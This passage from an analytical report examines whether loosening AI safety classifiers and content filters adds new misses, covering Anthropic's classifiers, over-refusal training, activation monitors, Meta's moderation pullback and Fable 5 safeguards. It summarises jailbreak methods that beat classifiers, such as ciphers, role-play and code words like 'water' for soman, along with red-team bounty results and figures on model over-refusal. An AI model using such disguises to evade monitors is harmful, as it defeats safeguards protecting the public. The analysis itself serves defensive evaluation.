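The rate of harmful responses rose by 83%, while over-refusal was already too low to fall much. The rise was small in child safety and self-harm, so it must have been larger in some other areas. The card doesn't fully break down the difference from Mythos 5, but it lists areas where Mythos 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Most of that 1.67-point gap came from illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of requests, illegal substances would have a lift of at least 8.

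Many of these responses were fairly mild. In one, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly and counted such details as harmful even when the response discouraged drug use.

In longer conversations, the model did worse than Mythos 5 on the more dangerous subjects of surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic calls the two models comparable overall, and its reviewers found that the new model still declined the most harmful steps. But it sometimes helped before finding out what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set, problems that a test of single requests would not have revealed.

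On Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the rate of harmful responses was almost the same for Fable 5 (0.46%) and Fable 5.1 (0.47%), while refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.59% to 0.34%. The larger rise in harmful responses therefore mostly affects developers who use the model without such instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November, so these figures don't describe the latest model.

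A new main model can raise the residual risk from one kind of harm even if the classifier stays the same, so the system's owner should recheck each kind of harm when either the main model or the classifier changes.

### A separate threshold for each kind of harm

Owners can offset some of these differences by setting a threshold for each category. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from Alibaba with 29 categories and thresholds from 10% to 99%. One version flags a text request as phishing at a score of 10%, but as involving dangerous weapons only at 89%.

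If these scores were true probabilities, the 89% threshold would imply that missing a weapons request is only about an eighth as bad as a false alarm. The thresholds probably compensate instead for the probe's tendency to score some categories higher than others. Separate thresholds reflect severity only if the owner deliberately sets lower ones for more harmful categories.

Retraining can make the old thresholds wrong. Lin and colleagues built three versions of the probe for the same main model, with thresholds for weapons of 89%, 74% and 55%. The 55% threshold was for text, and the same version's threshold for requests with images was 10%. An owner who retrains a classifier but keeps its old thresholds could loosen it for some kinds of harm and tighten it for others.

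As with indirect wording, lowering the threshold for one kind of harm helps only if the guard still ranks harmful requests of that kind above harmless ones; otherwise, the owner needs a better guard.

Separate thresholds also help little if a guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, as DeepSeek's do. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were 0 or 1, and limiting false alarms to 1% reduced its recall to about a tenth of its previous level.

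Categories also overlap, so changing one threshold can affect another kind of harm. Iris caught 84 of 110 requests about illegal activities, 73 by their score in that category and 11 by their score in a different one. Ovalle and colleagues note that illegal activities overlap with fraud, so raising the fraud threshold could let through requests about other crimes.

False alarms add up across categories too, because a high score in any one is enough to flag a harmless request. If no two categories flagged the same requests, each of 14 categories could flag about 0.36% of harmless requests and keep the total within 5%. In a test set with 1,716 harmless requests, like the one for Iris, that is about six requests per category. Each threshold would therefore depend on a few unusually high scores, so it could be far off on new traffic.

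Measuring recall for each category takes many harmful examples. If true recall is 80%, an owner needs about 250 harmful requests of one kind to estimate it to within five points, or about 3,400 for 14 kinds. Iris's test set had 87 to 157 of each kind. If 0.1% of requests were harmful and all kinds were equally common, a random sample would need about 3.4 million requests to include 3,400 harmful ones. Most owners would need prepared examples or a targeted search instead, but they could reuse the same labelled set after every change to count newly missed cases of each kind.

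## Whether false alarms can fall without new misses

The trade-off between misses and false alarms holds only while the classifier stays the same. A better classifier has a higher ROC curve, so its owner can reduce both errors at once. On this view, the risk doesn't have to move anywhere, because the old false alarms came from poor discrimination between harmful and harmless content, and a classifier that distinguishes them better removes those false alarms without adding misses.

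Suppose the owner in the million-request example installs a classifier with 97% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. False alarms fall from 19,980 to 4,995, and misses fall from 50 to 30. But the old classifier might have caught all 30 of those requests, and if they are harmful enough, residual risk can rise even though recall improves.

### Anthropic's first generation

The strongest evidence that false alarms and misses can both fall comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. To train them, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of rules on what to block and what to allow. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples for the rules, and the researchers added translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks.

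The prototype, which refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic, was hard to break. Testers could earn bounties of up to $15,000 for making it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

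To reduce false alarms, Sharma and colleagues added many rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and reworded the training examples in more ways. The new classifiers refused only about 1.74% of traffic, and they blocked more prompts than the prototype did in a sample of the testers' prompts.

False alarms and misses both seem to have fallen, but this test favours the new classifiers. The testers developed their prompts against the prototype, so the prompts target its weaknesses rather than those of the new classifiers. Only about 16% of the prompts drew a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards, so most of the others could not have revealed a miss.

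A version of the classifiers covering only chemical weapons cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise in false alarms was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. But this test compares a model with the classifiers to one without them, so it can't show whether moving away from the prototype let more jailbreaks through.

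In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the updated system. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The prototype had withstood a similar effort, so the less conservative system may have had weaknesses that the stored prompts did not reveal. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed and an automatic grader gave the public attackers quick feedback.

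The most successful attacks also differed between the two systems. Those against the prototype mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent or elicited very long answers, which scored well because of their length. Ciphers, role-play and code words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman, were among the most successful against the updated system. This pattern would be consistent with new misses concentrated in a few kinds of wording, but different attackers may also have tried different things.

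### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation system, which has separate input and output classifiers, and compared it with three successors. The first is the exchange classifier, which takes more compute because a larger model now checks every answer. The second puts a classifier about a third of the size in front of the exchange classifier and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. The third replaces the small classifier with a probe.

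In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Share of queries refused | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
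| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

From the first row to the last, refusals fell by nearly a third and the rate of serious weaknesses fell by almost three quarters. Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that compares the final system with the 0.38% published for the original classifiers, and the rebuilt version is a fairer baseline.

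The fall in weaknesses is less certain than it looks in the table. If the first and final systems were equally robust, testers would still find a gap this large in the final system's favour about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, an advantage over the first system that would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But the main models, questions and bounties also changed between campaigns, which could explain part of the difference. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

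Exchange classifiers can reduce both false alarms and misses because they score the request and the answer together. This gives them information that raising the threshold on the old pair of classifiers would not have added.

The probe, by contrast, helps because its mistakes differ enough from a guard model's that each can make up for some of the other's. It computes a weighted sum of activations from all the main model's layers after each token, and a running average stops one odd word from triggering a flag. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, with every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe did almost as well as a guard model built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe's scores matched the guard model's less closely than two guard models' scores matched each other. Pairing monitors rarely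 helped in Karne's tests, so the benefit depends on finding two monitors that make different mistakes.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, even though they all flagged the same share of WildChat conversations. A company that measures false alarms only on general traffic could therefore shift false alarms onto scientists without noticing.

These results support the claim that Anthropic made universal jailbreaks harder to find while refusing less, but they don't rule out new misses. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the attacks that the first generation blocked would succeed against the final system, and they don't count an attack that gets a single harmful answer as a serious weakness.

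Some of the remaining attacks may do less harm, because disguising a request can make the main model less capable. Two such disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

### Training chat models to refuse less

A chat model's own refusals also act as a filter, and researchers have tried to make them more precise. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. One language model writes a prompt that seems dangerous, and a second judges whether it is. The dataset includes the prompt only if at least one of several other models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless.

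Human annotators checked the roughly 1,100 prompts in the test set. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of them. The other 15,000 prompts are for training. Their example answers distinguish the safe reading of a prompt from the unsafe one, respond to the safe reading and add a caution about the unsafe one.

Zhang and colleagues report that training on these examples substantially reduced needless refusals without compromising overall safety. But their proposed measure for harmful prompts counts both refusals and "safe partial compliance", a constructive answer that avoids harmful content. A model that starts partly answering instead of refusing can keep the same score, so the result depends on how well the language model judge detects harmful details.

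The selection method could also let harmful prompts into the training data. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so harmful prompts that the other checks wrongly accept are especially likely to be selected.

Contrastive refinement instead changes how a model represents the prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that during safety training, a model's refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rise together. When the model learns to refuse a prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ also changes:

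change in probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly two prompts affect the model's weights, and it is high for a harmful prompt and its lookalike. Lu and colleagues therefore add a stage before the safety training that pushes the activations of 500 harmful prompts away from those of 250 lookalikes. The model can then learn to refuse the harmful prompts with less effect on the lookalikes.

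*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and the paper's own method, GOAL, on other models. GOAL finds the few main directions in which harmful examples push the model's weights, and removes those directions from the updates for harmless examples that resemble them. It also pushes the activations of the two groups apart.

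The wording of the refusals used in training also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock apology and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request, then trained models on the rationales alone.

The table shows how often models answered harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful, before and after each change. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, except in the last two rows, which use XSTest.

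| Method and model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% to 83% | 28% to 19% |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% to 71% | 5% to 6% |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama-3-8B | 59% to 85% | 7% to 9% |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% to 73% | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| GOAL, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% to 77% | 0.2% to 1.4% |
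| GOAL, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20% to 73% | 0.2% to 0.2% |
| GOAL, Gemma-7B | 62% to 70% | 2.5% to 1.2% |
| Rationales only, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% to 71% | 2% to 6% |
| Rationales only, Mistral-7B | 49% to 75% | 0% to 6% |

In three of the nine rows, the model answered more harmless prompts without answering more harmful ones, so training can improve the trade-off. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the most room to improve, since it initially answered more than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

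Harmful answers rise in the other six rows, and a small fall in a high safety score can mean many times more misses. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive refinement lowered the safety score from 99.8% to 96.5%. The percentages Chen and colleagues give imply 516 harmful prompts, so the number answered rose from 1 to 18, and at least 17 of those were new misses. GOAL raised the number answered from 1 to 7.

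For rationale-only training, the harmful prompts in the table come from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100. The Mistral model trained on full refusals answered none of them, so the six that the rationale-only version answered are all new misses. If the two versions were equally safe, all six changes would go in this direction only 1 time in 64.

On AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, the Llama model's rate stayed at 2%. Its average jailbreak success rate over four tests fell from 21% to 20%, even though the rate on SORRY-Bench worsened from 27% to 29%, partly because the rate on JailbreakBench fell from 11% to 8%.

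Kim and Kim also tested rationales that avoided naming the requested act. With these, the Llama model answered 66% of the XSTest prompts, up from 39%, while its answer rate stayed at 2% on MaliciousInstruct and rose from 2% to 3% on AdvBench. Rationales that did name the act raised the XSTest figure to 80%, but the rates on the two harmful prompt sets rose to 5% and 4%, respectively. Most of the XSTest gain therefore came with little measured increase in answers to harmful prompts.

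### Steering and internal monitors

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's refusals without retraining it. Plain refusal steering adds a fixed shift to the model's activations, which makes it refuse more often, including on harmless prompts. OPIUM tries to find a different shift that reproduces the steered model's activations on harmful prompts and the original model's on harmless ones.

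| Model and version | Harmless prompts fully answered | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 56.29% | 32.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain steering | 38.36% | 14.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OPIUM | 61.32% | 27.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.71% | 25.31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain steering | 38.99% | 15.31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM | 41.01% | 20.31% |

With OPIUM, the Qwen model fully answers more harmless prompts than the original does, and fewer attacks succeed. But switching from plain steering to OPIUM would make the model less conservative. It would fully answer 73 more of the 318 harmless prompts, and 43 more of the 320 attacks would succeed.

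We can test whether OPIUM improves the trade-off by comparing it with a random mixture of the original and steered models. If an owner sent 73% of prompts to the original Qwen model and the rest to the steered one, 27.5% of attacks would succeed, as with OPIUM, but the mixture would fully answer only about 51% of harmless prompts. OPIUM fully answers 61%, so it improves the trade-off for Qwen. For Llama, an even mixture would fully answer 41.35% of harmless prompts and let 20.31% of attacks through. OPIUM does no better, so it only moves Llama along the existing trade-off.

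Monitors that read a model's activations might catch harmful prompts that its refusals miss. In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues compared 38 such monitors with the main models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, typically about 4.5%. The refusals caught 32% of reworded harmful prompts.

To test whether a monitor merely copied the main model's decision, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that reflects only the prompt can't follow both decisions. Monitors that were largely independent of the main model's decision caught at most 3 percentage points more than refusals did in a typical model. The monitors that gained 4 to 10 points all followed the decision much more closely.

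Training on more labelled examples removed a linear probe's advantage over the model's refusals. The probe, which read activations just before the reply, caught 8.2 points more than refusals did when trained on 100 examples of each class, but 2.5 points less when trained on 2,000. With more training, its output depended more on the harm labels and less on the model's decision.

If a monitor adds little to the main model's own decision, the owner can't safely loosen other filters much. Separate text classifiers sometimes did better. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 39.5% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. Anthropic's probe was more successful, but it doesn't contradict these results because it targets a narrow range of weapons, reads the answer as well as the request, and was tested differently.

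### What the tests leave out

When Mishra and colleagues tested activation monitors on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, the monitors ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. On the reworded prompts, monitors that read activations at the end of the request and were trained on 2,000 examples per class did so only 65 to 81% of the time. An owner who compared an old monitor with a new one on the first set would therefore see two nearly perfect scores, even if the new one missed more of the reworded harmful requests.

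The harmful test set may also lack the kind of prompts that the change lets through. Over-refusal training teaches a model to answer prompts that look harmful but aren't, so the most likely new misses are harmful prompts written in the same style. Many standard harmful test sets instead contain prompts that state their aims openly. This gap appeared when Karne retrained Qwen3Guard with harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench. Recall fell on outside test sets but held at 91% on requests like those in the training data.

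How answers are judged can also hide misses. Lu and colleagues used a Llama Guard model to decide whether answers were safe, so any harmful answer it failed to recognise counted as a success. The 250 lookalikes they used in training came from XSTest, so their results on that test are weak evidence about unfamiliar prompts. Their OR-Bench results don't have this second problem.

A summary score can improve even when a model answers more harmful prompts. Kim and Kim report precision, the share of answered prompts that are harmless. With rationale-only training, Llama's precision rose from 94% to 95%, even though the model answered three times as many MaliciousInstruct prompts. Precision rose because the model also answered many more harmless prompts, so it is a poor measure of how many more harmful prompts the model answered.

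### What would establish "no new misses"

To support a claim of no new misses, a study has to report how many harmful cases the old classifier stopped but the new one passes. It should report this count separately from the newly caught cases and break it down by kind of harm, wording and severity. Even if none of 516 previously stopped cases gets through, the true rate of new misses could still be almost 0.6%. At that rate, the new classifier would miss five or six of the 950 harmful requests that the old one flags in the million-request example.

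The harmful test cases must include some that the new version of the classifier is likely to let through. If it was trained on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the test set needs harmful prompts in the same style, ideally in pairs that differ only in the detail that makes one of them harmful. Researchers should also run the old and new versions on real traffic and label a sample of the prompts that only the old version blocked, because a prepared test set covers only the problems they anticipated.

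The study must measure false alarms on the same traffic for both versions, with thresholds fixed before the test. It should report results for difficult subjects such as chemistry separately, because false alarms could fall overall while rising for people who work in those subjects.

If people will try to defeat the filter, the study should also have testers develop new attacks against both versions, with the same main model, questions, time and rewards. Researchers should then try every successful attack on the other version. An attack that fails against the old filter but works against the new one is a new miss, even if testers found fewer weaknesses in the new filter overall.

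## Two filters loosened in public use: Meta in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

Meta loosened the filters on Facebook and Instagram in early 2025, and Anthropic loosened those on Claude Fable 5 in August and September 2026. Meta regularly estimates how often people see content that breaks its rules, so its figures give some idea of where misses increased. Anthropic has published how much less often its classifiers intervene, but not how many more harmful requests get through.

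### What Meta changed

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters, which had scanned posts for any violation of its rules, would focus on illegal and severe violations. Meta would act on milder ones only after a user reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

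EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* lists terrorism, child exploitation and fraud among the severe violations the filters still screen for. Meta also kept automatically hiding some milder content, such as bullying, from teenagers.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes several changes Meta made at about the same time. The company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, gave some classifiers extra signals to improve their accuracy, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. In some cases, it also began to require more than one review before removing a post.

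Raising the thresholds should let through only borderline posts, but switching off a system lets through every post that only that system would have caught, including blatant violations, and those posts stay up until a user reports them. Meta's figures show only the combined effect of these changes.

### How Meta measures misses

Meta's main measure of misses is prevalence, its term for the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Elsewhere in this report, prevalence doesn't depend on the classifier, but Meta's figure does, because a post that the classifier removes before anyone sees it adds no views. Facebook (2019) compares the measure to testing air for pollution. Reviewers label a sample of views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one.

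The figure includes views of harmful posts that nobody has detected, that Meta wrongly decided to leave up, or that Meta had not yet acted on. Delays matter more now that Meta waits for users to report milder violations. If a bullying post stays up for a day before someone reports it, that day's views raise the figure even though Meta then removes the post.

Violations are so rare that measuring them takes a lot of labelling. With simple random sampling, Meta would need to label nearly 200,000 views in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 0.065% to 0.09%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper approach at Pinterest, where machine learning guides the sampling and a language model labels the samples.

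For bullying, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only content that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. If Meta misses a post that only people who know the victim would recognise as cruel, the miss doesn't affect its figure, however many people see the post. This gap resembles a guard model's weakness on indirect requests.

### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

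Meta estimated that 10 to 20% of its removals in December 2024, excluding those of large-scale spam, may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that weekly mistakes there had fallen by more than 75%.

Later reports give precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta estimates it by having reviewers relabel a sample of removed content. Two people may check an item, with a third to settle any disagreement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In the first half of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to the latest edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

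SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. As a rough illustration, suppose Meta used to remove 100 posts in the United States, 15 of them by mistake, and then cut its mistakes by 75%, to 3.75. If 90% of its removals are now correct, it removes only 37.5 posts, and its correct removals have fallen from 85 to about 34. If 95% are correct, they have fallen only to about 71. Meta's precision figures are worldwide, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth in the United States.

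EMARKETER reports that Meta took down 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassing content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.9 million a year earlier. Later in 2025, Social Media Today reported that proactive detection of bullying, which means finding it before a user reports it, had dropped by 20%.

### Which content people saw more of

Meta's summaries mostly give prevalence for the categories that changed, so the table has gaps.

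| Share of views | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | – | – | – |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | – | – | – | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | – | – | – | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
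| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | – | – | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | – |

The first two columns are the most useful for judging the change. Per million views on Facebook, about 250 more were of violent or graphic content and about 100 more were of bullying. Most other categories stayed about the same. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in such posts in March, and the rise in violent content partly to more sharing and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Violent content rose again in the second quarter, and Meta cited only its efforts to reduce mistakes.

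According to Meta, loosening the filter led people to see more violent content on Facebook, with no comparable rise in most other categories. This is some evidence that the new misses were concentrated in a few categories.

The later figures are harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta changed how it trains the reviewers who label the samples, and it says this largely explains that quarter's rises. The increase from about 0.09% to 0.19% or more therefore can't all be new misses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards, which could make the 2026 figures less comparable with earlier ones.

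Violent content on Facebook fell by about a fifth in the last quarter of 2025, after Meta adjusted its automatic detection. This suggests that better detection could have caught many of the earlier misses. Meta attributes the rise in 2026 to real-world events. It also reports that language models helped reduce nudity on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. Overall precision stayed at about 91%, so better classifiers may have reduced missed nudity without causing more mistakes. However, Meta gives no separate precision figure for nudity.

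The prevalence figures could also hide a large change in one country. Suppose Americans account for a tenth of Facebook views, and bullying doubles from 0.065% to 0.13% of their views. If nothing changes elsewhere, the worldwide figure rises only to 0.0715%, within the range Meta reported for early 2025.

### New rules and the abuse of politicians

Meta narrowed its rules at the same time. Zuckerberg announced that the company would drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta's first report after the announcement reflects both changes. A post that the new rules allow doesn't count towards prevalence, even if the old filters would have removed it. The reported prevalence of hateful conduct could therefore stay flat while people saw more of what the old rules banned.

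Removals give a rough idea of how much the new rules mattered. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell by 54%, from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, while removals for bullying fell by 35%. If looser enforcement alone had cut hateful conduct removals by 35%, Meta would have removed 4.8 million pieces of content. The new rules might account for the remaining drop of 1.4 million, but enforcement may have loosened more for hateful conduct than for bullying. To separate the two effects, Meta could label a sample of content views under both the old and new rules.

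The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

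Both could be right. Hateful and bullying comments together rose by about 47,000, while people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. A rise that small would not noticeably affect a worldwide average, even though its effects could be severe for the people targeted. The new rules may also allow some of these comments.

The group's figures are weak evidence that looser filters caused the rise. The counts could also have gone up because lawmakers received more comments or because politics became angrier. A comparison with lawmakers' accounts on a platform that had not changed its filters would help separate these explanations.

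### Anthropic's tiers of cyber use and its safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 must handle many "dual use" requests, which could help either an attacker or a defender. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four tiers. The second tier includes exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability.

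| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
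| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow, though the classifier blocks some |

Anthropic blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of its safety margin, the probably harmless content that it deliberately sets a classifier to flag. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, expecting to block more harmless requests but miss fewer harmful ones.

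A safety margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a plain request for an exploit scores 0.9, and an attacker can disguise it to score 0.4. A classifier with a threshold of 0.2 flags both versions. If its owner shrinks the margin by raising the threshold to 0.6, the classifier flags only the plain one. An owner who tested only plain requests would not find this new miss.

If scores matched the tiers perfectly, shrinking the margin would release only low-risk and benign requests. In practice, many of the newly missed cases would probably be harmful requests in mild wording, as they were when Karne raised the thresholds of guard models.

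### Fable 5 from June to August

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8. With earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. Models of this class could predict better than specialised models how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Designers of gene therapies need this skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need it too.

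The first change to the classifiers made them stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

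By Anthropic's account, this did little to reduce residual risk. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers when the classifier blocks Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Programmers therefore faced more false alarms to block output that a flagged user could still get from Opus 4.8.

Making a safeguard visible can also lead to more false alarms. Hidden safeguards are harder for attackers to probe, so they can target a narrower range of content. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a June statement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in which Anthropic apologised for using safeguards that users couldn't see. Anthropic warned that making them visible would mean more false alarms until it improved the classifiers.

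In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier by narrowing its rules and retraining it on new examples. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Anthropic says users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

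Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said the update cut all biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said the classifiers fired 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. The first figure includes correct fallbacks, while the second covers only some of the false alarms. Neither figure sets an upper bound on new misses.

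The only published result about misses is that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. Anthropic gives no miss rate, and even a very low one could matter. In an invented example, the launch classifier flags 100,000 biology requests a day and the new one releases 85,000 of them. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of those 85,000 and found nothing harmful, up to about one in 1,000 could still be harmful, or 85 a day. "Generally" is therefore too vague for a subject in which Anthropic says misuse could be catastrophic.

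Anthropic's diagram of the update arranges requests in a line from harmless to harmful. In the diagram, the boundary moves towards the harmful end but leaves a safety margin, so all the newly allowed requests are very likely harmless. The diagram would be accurate if Anthropic had only raised the threshold of a classifier that ranked requests well. But Anthropic retrained the classifier, so the update may also have allowed harmful requests far from the old boundary.

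Anthropic also changed the fallback model for flagged biology requests from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If Opus 5 gives a harmful user more help than Opus 4.8 did, each correct flag prevents less harm, and residual risk could rise even if the classifier misses no additional harmful requests.

### Fable 5.1 in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with looser cyber classifiers. It says that they produce 60% fewer false positives, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The two figures measure different things, because interventions fell partly because Anthropic now permits a kind of request that it used to block. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, which people usually have to analyse without the source code.

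Suppose interventions fell from 100 to 40. If 30 of the 60 that disappeared were on searches for vulnerabilities in source code, only the other 30 disappeared because of better recognition of harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction came from each.

The 60% reduction is relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the July classifier. That classifier flagged more harmless coding than the launch version did. If it had raised interventions by half, for example, a 60% reduction from that level would be only a 40% reduction from the level at launch.

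In July, Anthropic meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. The September rule depends instead on whether the user has the source code, so it seems to allow some of these searches, which were in the high-risk tier two months earlier. Under the July rules, they would count as newly missed cases.

Anthropic argues that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This argument is weaker for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. But even there, the new permission may add little harm, because Opus 5 already allowed these searches for all users. In a test on 228 open-source projects, the model underlying Fable 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. The gap was larger for writing exploits, where the newer model reached the top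 grade on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. Fable 5.1's classifiers are still meant to block exploit writing.

Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 but is more capable, so the same number of missed requests could do more harm. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model still can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, again with cyber and biology safeguards. It had recently expanded the programmes that give approved organisations access to Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions. Such programmes can spare professionals many false alarms while the same requests stay blocked for everyone else.

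### Tests of the Fable 5.1 classifiers

Anthropic tested the new cyber classifiers on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk tiers and says they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they reach the top of its scale. That is reassuring about the kinds of request in the test, but there could still be new misses among requests outside it.

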